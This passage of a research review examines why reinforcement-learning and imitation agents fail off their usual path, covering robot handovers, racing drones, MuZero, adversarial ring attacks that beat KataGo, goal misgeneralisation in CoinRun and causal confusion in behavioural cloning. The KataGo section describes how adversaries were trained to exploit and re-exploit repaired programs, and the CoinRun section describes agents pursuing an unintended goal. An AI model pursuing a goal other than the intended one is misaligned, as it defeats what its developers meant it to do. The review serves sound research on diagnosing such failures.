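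SAC generally failed least, and Lan and colleagues suggest this is because its entropy bonus rewards varied actions. A replay buffer alone does not explain the difference, since TD3 also has one and its agents failed 60.5 per cent of Humanoid handovers from other TD3 agents. In the mazes, old data can preserve an agent's ability to handle a detour, but neither off-policy algorithm kept enough of that ability on the Humanoid robot.

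A four-legged robot like Ant rarely falls over, whatever posture it starts from, so its low failure rates don't show that Ant agents learned a more general way of walking. Lan and colleagues left out a fifth robot, HalfCheetah, because its simulator does not end the run after a fall, so there is no standard way to count failures.

To train policies to act well when their readings were slightly wrong, Lan and colleagues disturbed the observations during training, using SA-PPO for Humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the other robots. On states from ordinary PPO agents, this lowered the failure rate from 81.6 to 63.2 per cent for Humanoid and from 56.5 to 36.8 per cent for Hopper, but raised it from 70.1 to 75.1 per cent for Walker2d.

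When a reading is slightly wrong, the robot is still in roughly the posture the readings indicate, and its usual action is still about right. After a handover, however, the readings are accurate but the agent has never had to correct the posture it is in, so it needs a different action. Lan and colleagues had more success with a method that restarts training from the agent's own earlier states.

Unlike the Amidar agents, which overrated unfamiliar states, the SAC agents in Humanoid underrated many that they could handle. In states from other SAC agents, the test agent's average Q-value was 103 where it went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 in its own states. When it succeeded, it earned about as much over the next 500 steps as the other agent had (2,733 against 2,743), so the estimate of 305 was too low. An operator might be able to use a falling estimate as a sign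 that SAC is in trouble, but this would not have worked for the Amidar agents.

### A racing drone and one extra gate

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports similar brittleness in racing-drone policies that fly very fast. The researchers used PPO to train one policy per racetrack, where a track is a series of gates. The policy receives the drone's orientation, its velocities, its previous action and the positions of the next two gates, but no flight path to follow.

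Green and colleagues took a drone policy trained on a figure-of-eight track and added a gate directly on its usual path. The drone did not need to change course, but after flying through the new gate it became unstable and crashed. In a second test, they ran a policy trained on the BigS track on the Kidney track. The drone turned right after the first gate, as BigS had required, although Kidney required a left turn, and it crashed.

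They conclude that each policy had in effect memorised a single trajectory. As further evidence, they plotted the values learned for positions around a gate during training. High values formed one narrow corridor for the single-track policy and a broad region for a policy trained on many tracks.

The extra gate is a good demonstration, but Green and colleagues do not report the number of trials. Like an unfamiliar barrier in the office robot's corridor, the new gate also changes what the policy observes, which could explain the initial disturbance. The later crash is more informative because the two gates after the extra one were the original ones. The policy should therefore have been back in familiar states unless the disturbance had already pushed the drone off its usual path. If it had, the policy was unable to recover.

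The broader test has clearer numbers, but it uses new tracks, so it measures generalisation to new environments rather than to other states in the same environment. Single-track policies completed 0.0 per cent of attempts on tracks they had not trained on. A policy that had trained on a changing set of tracks completed 69.8 per cent, which shows that many of the tracks could be flown.

That policy was more flexible than the specialists but slower. Green and colleagues report that it was 14.52 per cent slower over four well-known tracks, which matches their lap times if the gap is divided by the slower policy's time. Its laps took about 18 per cent longer than the specialists' on average, ranging from 9 per cent longer on one track (5.14 seconds against 4.70) to 37 per cent longer on Kidney (3.20 against 2.34).

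### What MuZero's model gets wrong

An agent that plans ahead may also fail in situations it has never met if it learned its predictive model from its own runs, because the model may be accurate only near those runs. If the agent can predict what its actions will do in a new situation, it could work out a response.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards and values without predicting the next screen or board. To choose an action, it uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions in a search tree.

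He and colleagues compared predicted with actual rewards. For a sequence of h actions, the error is

|(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁)|

where r is the reward the environment gives at each step and u is the reward the model predicts. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states that each agent visited, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. Cart Pole has two actions, for example, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sequences per state.

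The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with training. He and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes more predictable over time, so the model is trained on fewer alternatives. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also evaluated the same agent's later, better policies poorly. Planning with such a model can miss a good plan because the model wrongly predicts a poor result.

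MuZero can still play well because its search does not treat all actions alike. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(z,a) + c × π(a|z) × √N / (1 + n)

Here z is the model's internal state, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this state, n is the number that then took action a, c is a weight that changes slowly with N, and π(a|z) is the policy network's probability for the action. With equal n, an action with a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus ninety times as large as one with 0.01. Most simulations therefore go to actions the agent already favours, which are also the ones its model predicts best.

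He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the learned value estimates at the ends of the simulated sequences with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the true rules.

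These tests started from familiar states and varied only what came next, so they do not measure how well MuZero would perform after a handover. They do make it doubtful that planning would prevent failures there. The policy steers the search away from the model's worst errors, but also away from unusual actions, which may be the right ones after a detour.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

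In Go, the states a program reaches depend partly on its opponent. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play). It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". It is extremely strong in ordinary play. The leading South Korean player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a match against it in July 2026 despite a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin went on to win the match 2–1, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

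A program that loses to human amateurs can beat KataGo with a strange strategy. Researchers trained this adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for beating that copy. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that it could also win at ten million visits. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

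The ring positions are legal, and two players can reach them from an empty board. In self-play, however, KataGo plays both sides, and it does not play like the adversary. In relay evaluation, Lan and colleagues sampled states from good runs without knowing whether the next agent would fail, whereas the Go adversary searched for failures over many training games. Its 97.3 per cent win rate shows that KataGo has a serious weakness, but does not measure how often KataGo would meet it by chance.

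Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, starting some self-play games from ring positions. These made up 0.08 per cent of self-play games in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a per cent. The second repair alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

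The first two repairs worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The table shows how often the new adversaries won with ring attacks.

| Repaired program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
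| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these programs search far more than the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues treat as the threshold for superhuman play. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location or the stones inside them. A person who understands the trick would hardly notice the change, but what KataGo had learned about one version did not transfer reliably to the next.

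The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. That adversary still used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

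A later design performed better, but on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 existing games by the original adversary, this reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They did not train a new adversary against their network, so the improvement may not last against an opponent that adapts. KataGo's developers had also stopped the original attack, but new versions of it succeeded.

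The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not cover KataGo's later versions. In August 2026, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that chaotic, apparently foolish play still beats the best programs, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His remark, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), is a player's account and not a controlled test.

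Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against its own style has little incentive to explore others. The networks that Ju and colleagues compared suggest that self-play is not the whole explanation. Both were trained on a million games between strong human players, and the purely convolutional one still had the attack probability of 70.44 per cent. Strong human players probably build such rings about as rarely as KataGo does, so either source of games could give a network few examples of them.

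## Whether ignored information explains these failures

An agent that fails off its usual path may have ignored information it needed, as policy confounding predicts, but there are at least three other explanations. Its network may never have trained on anything like the new state, so its output there is little better than a guess. The agent may be pursuing a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Or the new state may be harder for any agent.

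| Explanation | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| Ignored variable | Changing the variable does not change the agent's action, although the best action is now different. The network responds to the new state as if it were a familiar one. |
| Poor extrapolation | The network represents the new state as unlike anything in its training data, and its actions or value estimates are unreliable. |
| Different goal | The agent acts competently but ends up somewhere other than the intended goal. |
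| Harder state | Even agents that trained on this state do poorly. |

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) formally separates errors due to missing information from errors due to unfamiliar states. In one example, an agent searches a grid for a goal and observes only whether each move brought it closer or further away. Its policy is a lookup table indexed by its last few moves and observations, with entries for runs that start within three steps of the goal.

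When the agent started 50 steps away and remembered only one or two steps, it made many mistakes, because the same memory required different moves in different places. A memory of four steps worked best. Longer memories gave the agent more information but increased mistakes again, because many histories had no entry in the table and the agent then moved at random.

One can count the missing entries in a table, but a neural network always produces an output, so it is harder to tell why it went wrong. The two causes can also coincide. In Diversion, the row digit never changes on the usual route. If the digit for the top row is 0, the weights on that input receive no updates there, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. The agent's response to the bottom row then depends on the weights that remain from early training.

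### Distances in the Amidar network

Witty and colleagues looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside their Amidar agent by comparing the network's last-layer activations for test states with those for training states. The agent generally did worse in states that were further from the training data. It failed worst in states with filled line segments or a new starting place for the player, which were far from the training data. Witty and colleagues concluded that the agent did not "recognize" these states, and contrasted this with a network that fails because it conflates different states.

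This favours poor extrapolation over an ignored variable as the explanation. The difficulty of the altered versions is not a good explanation either, since agents trained on them did well. But these distances are for unreachable states, so they are weaker evidence about failures on other policies' paths. A large distance also does not prove that the network uses every variable it needs, since a filled segment might change the activations a great deal while the network ignores an enemy's position.

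The agent's overestimates in unfamiliar states fit both explanations. It could be mistaking a bad position for a familiar good one, or its network could be extrapolating too optimistically.

### Are the humanoid handovers policy confounding?

Lan and colleagues found robot failures after handovers, which Suau and colleagues describe as "a simple form of policy confounding". Suau and colleagues reason that because the simulator is deterministic, an agent with a fixed policy can memorise the best action for each state it meets, possibly relying on irrelevant features of its posture. In 2025, Suau again listed the handovers as evidence of policy confounding.

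The value estimates for Humanoid suggest instead that the agents failed because the states were unfamiliar. If a SAC agent's Q-network did not distinguish another agent's states from its own agent's, its Q-values should have stayed about as high as usual. They were much lower, even in states from which the agent went on to succeed, so the Q-network did distinguish them.

The Hopper results are less clear. The average Q-value was 363 in the agent's own states and 337 in the other agents' states where it failed, so the agent could have confused the two. But the failing runs earned 1,032 over the next 500 steps, compared with 1,872 for the agents that had supplied the states, which suggests that the robot stayed up for about 275 steps on average. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, rewards after 275 steps make up about 6 per cent of the value (0.99²⁷⁵), so an estimate of 337 may have been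 roughly right.

SAC's policy network is separate from its Q-network, and it could ignore a reading that the Q-network uses. Lan and colleagues did not change individual readings to see how the policy responded. So although the Humanoid results favour poor extrapolation as the explanation, they do not rule out that the policy ignored a variable.

### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent learns when it cannot gather its own experience. They trained two copies of Double-DQN on the same batches of data in the same order. The copies started with different random weights, and only the "active" one chose the actions that produced the data. On 57 Atari games, the "passive" one generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two ranked different actions highest in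 more than 75 per cent of states on average.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one way this can happen. The highest Q-value in DQN's training target may belong to an action that never appears in the data. If the network overestimates that action's value, the error spreads back to earlier states. An agent that collects its own data would try the action and discover the mistake.

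To test this explanation, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but most of the gap in performance remained. They concluded that the spread of errors worsens the problem but is not its main cause.

In a second experiment, they copied a trained agent and stopped training the original, which kept playing. They then trained the copy on the data from this play. The copy played well at first, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. This also happened when the copy only had to predict the returns in the data. It predicted them well for common actions but badly for rare ones, and sometimes chose a rare action because it overestimated that action's value.

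The gap shrank when the active agent took more random actions. Sticky actions made little difference, because they do not introduce actions that the agent would otherwise avoid. When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

The second experiment shows that narrow data can ruin a network that already performs well, which makes it more plausible that the T-Maze agent forgot how to use the signal. But the copy never trained on data from its own behaviour, so, unlike a T-Maze agent, it could not correct even the mistakes it made in ordinary play. Suau and colleagues list the passive-learning results among the early evidence for policy confounding, but they too attribute the failures to extrapolation errors.

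Results on network size do not clearly distinguish between the explanations. In Cart Pole, Ostrovski and colleagues found a smaller gap with wider networks and a larger gap with deeper ones. In Amidar, however, Witty and colleagues improved generalisation by halving the width of the fully connected layers.

An agent can assign an ordinary value to an unfamiliar state. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, trained driving agents on roundabouts with either only cars or only bicycles, then tested them in mixed traffic. Conservative Q-learning gave similar Q-values to mixed and familiar traffic. An agent that ignored vehicle type could produce the same result, so similar Q-values are weak evidence for either explanation.

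It was possible to handle the mixed traffic, since another type of model had almost half as many crashes. But no policy could have encountered it in training, so the test does not measure out-of-trajectory generalisation. Duan and colleagues point out that more exploration would not have helped.

### When the agent pursues the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game where the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced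 the problem.

They also compared the agent's value estimates for images with and without the coin, and found no discernible difference. In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The policy had learned to move right, and the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall. This mismatch is a good reason not to use a Humanoid policy's Q-values to infer what the policy ignores.

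The CoinRun agent relied on a correlation built into the levels. Even an agent that moved at random would have found the coin only at the right-hand end, so more exploration could not have broken the correlation. An agent can break the T-Maze's correlation just by behaving differently in the same maze.

Goal misgeneralisation describes what an agent does, while policy confounding describes where a correlation came from, so both can apply to the same failure, as when the T-Maze agent slips on the ice and then walks competently to the wrong goal. A Humanoid robot that falls over after a handover has failed to keep its balance rather than pursued the wrong goal.

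This difference affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model. Better predictions of its actions' consequences should reduce incompetent failures. If the agent's model of reward is wrong, however, better predictions may help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Varying the environment does not always help either. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned wrong goals. Methods that selected levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, were more robust.

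Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' choices in unfamiliar environments can be quite orderly. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, each with its own sequence of one or two goals. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

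1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores correctly predicted the more common choice in 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, a higher rate than they would have achieved if the agents had chosen erratically.

Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did, and the first goal still affected them after training on the second. Brown and Young explain such effects with a model in which training raises the values of a goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, it starts with a value of 2 from red, so training raises red to 3 and diamond only to 1. Without the first stage, red and diamond would each have reached 2.

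An agent may therefore learn little about one feature because another already accounts for the reward. In this study, though, the experimenters chose which colours and shapes went together, so the agents' behaviour did not create the correlation. It also covers only simple mazes, one network design and one training run per agent.

### How to diagnose a failure

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a failure in four steps:

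1. Change one input to the policy while holding the others fixed, choosing a change that should alter the best action. If the action probabilities stay the same, the policy is ignoring that input.
2. Restart the agent from matched states that differ only in the same variable. Start a second, capable agent from those states too. If it also fails, the states may simply be harder.
3. Train new agents in the unchanged environment with more varied policies, for example by adding random actions or keeping older data. If they no longer fail, the original agent's experience was too narrow. If only a change to the environment helps, the correlation probably came from the environment.
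4. Compare the results. Policy confounding is the likely cause if the agent ignores a variable that varied in training, fails where its usual correlation breaks, and uses the variable again after more varied training. If the policy responds to the variable but chooses badly, poor extrapolation is more likely.

The third step is not enough by itself, because more varied experience can help with both an ignored variable and poor extrapolation. It also helps to check at each restart whether the agent is competently pursuing a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest a formal test that compares how probable a trajectory is for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 0.9999 for an agent heading for the wrong place and at 0.07 for one that got stuck.

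| Study | Changed one input | Checked whether the states were harder | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues | Signal in the T-Maze | DQN coped with the same detours | Random actions and buffer size |
| Witty and colleagues | Single parts of the game, judged by reward | Trained agents on the altered versions | Random opening actions |
| Lan and colleagues | No | Tested the agents that supplied the states | Starting states |
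| Ostrovski and colleagues | No | No | Random actions, buffer size and source of data |
| Langosco and colleagues | Presence of the coin, for value estimates | No | Levels, but not policies |
| Brown and Young | Pairs of objects | No | Goals, but not policies |

The T-Maze experiments come closest to the full procedure, but they did not repeat the input test on the agents with more varied training. For Humanoid, a useful next experiment would change one posture reading at a time and compare the policy's response with that of an agent that recovers from the same position.

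## Causal confusion when an agent imitates demonstrations

Many robots and driving programs learn by copying a demonstrator instead of by seeking reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. A person or another program performs the task while a recorder stores each observation o with the demonstrator's action a. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

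Σ log π(a|o)

over all the recorded pairs. Developers can hold back some recordings and check how well the clone predicts the demonstrator's actions.

This check can miss a serious fault. Suppose a driving clone's input includes both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so the light predicts braking very well, and a clone that brakes only when the light is on will do well on the held-back recordings. On the road, it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced this example and the term "causal confusion", which means that an imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them.

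### Extra information can make a clone worse

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a car that has to get up a hill), the one-legged robot Hopper and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two clones with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One clone also received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol on the game screen. That clone needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's actions in held-out data better than the other clone but scored lower when it played.

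Because the harmful input in these experiments was added on purpose, the paper also cites an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The clone that received the car's own recent path as an extra input had a lower prediction error (0.834 against 0.989 without it), but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

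Their remedy is to work out which inputs the clone should use. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, which comes to 8 for MountainCar and 16,384 for Hopper's 14 inputs. They trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. They then chose between the subsets in one of two ways:

- **Running the policies:** the program tries different subsets in the environment and estimates from the returns how much each input helps or hurts.
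- **Asking the demonstrator:** the program finds states where the subsets disagree most about what to do, and asks the demonstrator for the right action there.

After tens of episodes of running the policies on MountainCar and Hopper, the clone performed nearly as well as one without the extra input. Asking the demonstrator also helped on these two tasks but did not work on the Atari games.

The researchers could not identify the right inputs from recordings alone, because in MountainCar the previous state and action almost completely determine the current state. Once they accounted for the past, none of the three inputs gave more than 0.03 bits of information about the demonstrator's action, and the irrelevant input gave the most.

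### Stopped cars and copied actions

A similar fault can arise without a deliberately added input. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained clones in a driving simulator and gave them the car's speed, which they need to control it. In the demonstrations, a car stopped at a red light almost always stays still in the next frame. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They tried to reduce it by also training the network to predict the speed from the camera image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free road ahead.

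In the copycat problem, a clone repeats the previous action, which it can often infer from two successive observations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A clone that always repeats the last action is wrong only in the one frame of this demonstration where the driver switches from brake to throttle, but when it has to drive by itself, it never leaves the light.

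Wen and colleagues expect a clone to copy past actions when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can recover past actions from its observations. To test for copying, they trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. The clones were more predictable than their demonstrators in all six simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about one-eighth of that for the demonstrator.

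Their remedy trains the clone against a second network, which is trained to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features. The clone learns to remove information about the previous action from these features, except for what it needs to predict the current action. The table gives average rewards for three of the tasks. It also includes DAgger, a method that collects the demonstrator's choice of action in states the clone has reached, adds these choices to the training data and retrains the clone.

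| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two observations, copying discouraged | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks, because the clones could not see velocities and had to infer them. A history can therefore both be useful and encourage copying. In Hopper, a simpler version of the remedy increased the error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold but more than doubled the reward. De Haan and colleagues' method scored below plain two-observation cloning in all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it, probably because it needs inputs that separate relevant from irrelevant information.

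### Mistaken causes or unfamiliar states?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They attribute these failures to covariate shift, meaning that the clone meets a different mix of situations in use than in training. The clone's actions affect its later inputs, so if it brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, and it brakes again. De Haan and colleagues agree that this shift occurs but think it does damage because the clone has mistaken something that merely accompanies the action for its cause.

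Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing is confounded in these experiments, because the clone observes all the relevant variables. Cloning would recover the demonstrator's rule given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that rule. They therefore attribute the clone's failure to limited data or an unsuitable network.

Whether more demonstrations are enough depends on the task. They are enough if the network can represent the demonstrator's rule exactly. If it cannot, but the demonstrator occasionally visits every state the imitator might reach, developers can use a simulator to find which states the imitator visits and give those more weight in training. If the imitator reaches states that the demonstrator never visits, the imitator has to query the demonstrator online, as DAgger does.

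Mistakes can compound when an agent imitates demonstrations. If the agent errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps, because each mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. DAgger trains the agent on the states it reaches itself, which lowers the limit to Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, DAgger lowers the limit from 100 mistakes to 1.

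Both accounts predict that online queries will help, so DAgger's success is not evidence for one over the other. They differ more on how many queries are necessary. De Haan and colleagues' method needs only enough answers to choose between sets of inputs, and they report that DAgger took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The evidence on whether more data helps is mixed. Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 demonstrations with and without the previous action. Including it did no harm on MountainCar, where the average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without. On Walker2d, the average fell from 5,349 without it to 4,451 with it, though results varied widely between runs. They did not report this comparison for Hopper or the Atari games, so it only partly answers de Haan and colleagues. Codevilla and colleagues found that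 more data could worsen driving in new surroundings, which they attribute to ordinary driving accumulating in the data faster than rare events.

### The previous action at a traffic light

An example with invented numbers for the traffic light shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose the light is red half the time and changes on 1 per cent of frames, and the demonstrator always brakes at red and drives at green. The clone's network misreads the light on 5 per cent of frames, independently each time. If the network receives only the camera image, its best policy is to follow its reading, which matches the demonstrator on 95 per cent of frames. If it also receives the previous action, it can match the demonstrator on 99 per cent of frames by copying that action.

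It has no reason to do anything else. When the previous action was to brake and the network reads green, the probability that the demonstrator drove is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

Braking is therefore still the better prediction. The clone with more information predicts better and never leaves the light.

More recordings of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.16 but would not raise it. They would help only if the network also learned from them to recognise the light more accurately. Once it misread the light in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, driving off at green would become the better prediction.

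Online queries, by contrast, change the mix of data. In 1,000 recorded frames where the previous action was to brake, the network classifies the light as green in about 59, and the demonstrator drove in only 9 or 10 of those. Suppose the clone stalls at a green light for 100 frames, and the demonstrator answers "drive" for each. That adds about 95 frames classified as green, and the probability of driving in such frames rises to 68 per cent. The clone now sets off, but it would also sometimes set off at a red light it misread as green.

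The causal diagram explains why both sides have a point:

previous action ← earlier light → current light → current action

If the clone knows the current light exactly, the previous action adds no information, and Spencer and colleagues are right that nothing is confounded. If the clone misreads the light, the true light is a partly hidden common cause. They concede that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. The same problem arises when the logs omit something the demonstrator knew. In this example, the two diagnoses describe the same failure, and whether more data would fix it depends on how well the clone can perceive what the demonstrator responded to.

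### A bookshelf and a white background

Some misleading cues do not depend on the clone's actions. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a book from a shelf. It had to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it, and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but most horizontal pulls took place against a white background and most vertical pulls against another colour. In the test, the background was always white. The robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

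Agia and colleagues then scored each demonstration by estimating how much it had contributed to the robot's actions in test runs. A contribution raised the score if the run succeeded and lowered it if the run failed. The method identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful. When retrained without the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of trials. A competing method, which learned to distinguish successful from failed states, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

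Pulling a book does not change the background, so feedback between actions and inputs cannot explain this failure. The robot improved with half as much data because the remaining demonstrations were better balanced. The researchers created the correlation themselves, so the result does not show how common such correlations are in ordinary robot data.

Demonstrators can also explain their actions. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the robot may learn to reach for a spot beside a bowl because the cup it should pick up always stood there in the demonstrations. The teachers therefore attach markers to the objects that matter and describe what they are doing.

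These problems persist in newer robots. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often hurts robot imitation, and that copying is only one reason. BPP gives the robot a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole history. Large models that control robots from images and instructions can also tie a task to a camera angle or background, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026).

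### When a correction cancels the original policy

A robot can also keep a pretrained model unchanged and learn small corrections to it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, let an operator take over when the robot goes wrong. A small second network learns from these takeovers, and the robot adds its output to the original model's action. The training target is

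correction = operator's action − model's action

A correction network that takes the model's action as an input can learn to cancel the original model. Suppose the model would move the gripper 5 mm and the operator moves it 3 mm, so the correction is 3 − 5 = −2 mm. The network can get the −5 by reversing the sign of its input, and then has to predict the 3 from the camera images. This means it has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this training problem is equivalent to behavioural cloning, however much data there is.

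Their solution is to withhold the model's action and give the network only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the original model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Corrections raised this to 95.0 per cent, but success fell to 40.0 per cent when the network received the model's action as an input. On a real robot that inserted plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. Retraining the whole model with a version of DAgger, using the same amount of human work, raised it to only 20.0 per cent.

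Guo and colleagues call the failure causal confusion and write that "no amount of data removes" the shortcut. More data indeed cannot remove the equivalence, but the harm depends on the amount of data. With enough takeovers and a large enough network, behavioural cloning could learn the task well. In this respect, the result fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and unsuitable networks.

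### Where the correlation comes from

In policy confounding, the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation, as it did in the T-Maze. An agent trained by behavioural cloning learns from someone else's behaviour, so the correlation between successive actions comes from the demonstrator, and the correlation between background and pulling motion came from the people who arranged the demonstrations. Random actions or a larger replay buffer kept the T-Maze agent's data varied, but in ordinary behavioural cloning nothing the agent does changes the recorded demonstrations.

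The failures also appear at different times. The T-Maze agent does well until something pushes it off its usual route, whereas a clone's own mistakes can take it into situations the demonstrator rarely or never faced. A clone that stalls at green lights fails an ordinary driving test, even if it passed every check on held-out recordings. Further training by reinforcement would discourage the clone's copying because stalling would reduce its reward, but the T-Maze agent's habit doesn't reduce its reward in training.

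## When the logs omit what the demonstrator knew

Behavioural cloning copies a demonstrator's actions regardless of how well they turned out. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it may find a better policy than the demonstrator's. It learns from a fixed set of logged data and cannot try out actions itself. Liao, Ren and Yang point out in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) that this suits fields such as healthcare, where records are plentiful but experiments can be costly, slow or unsafe.

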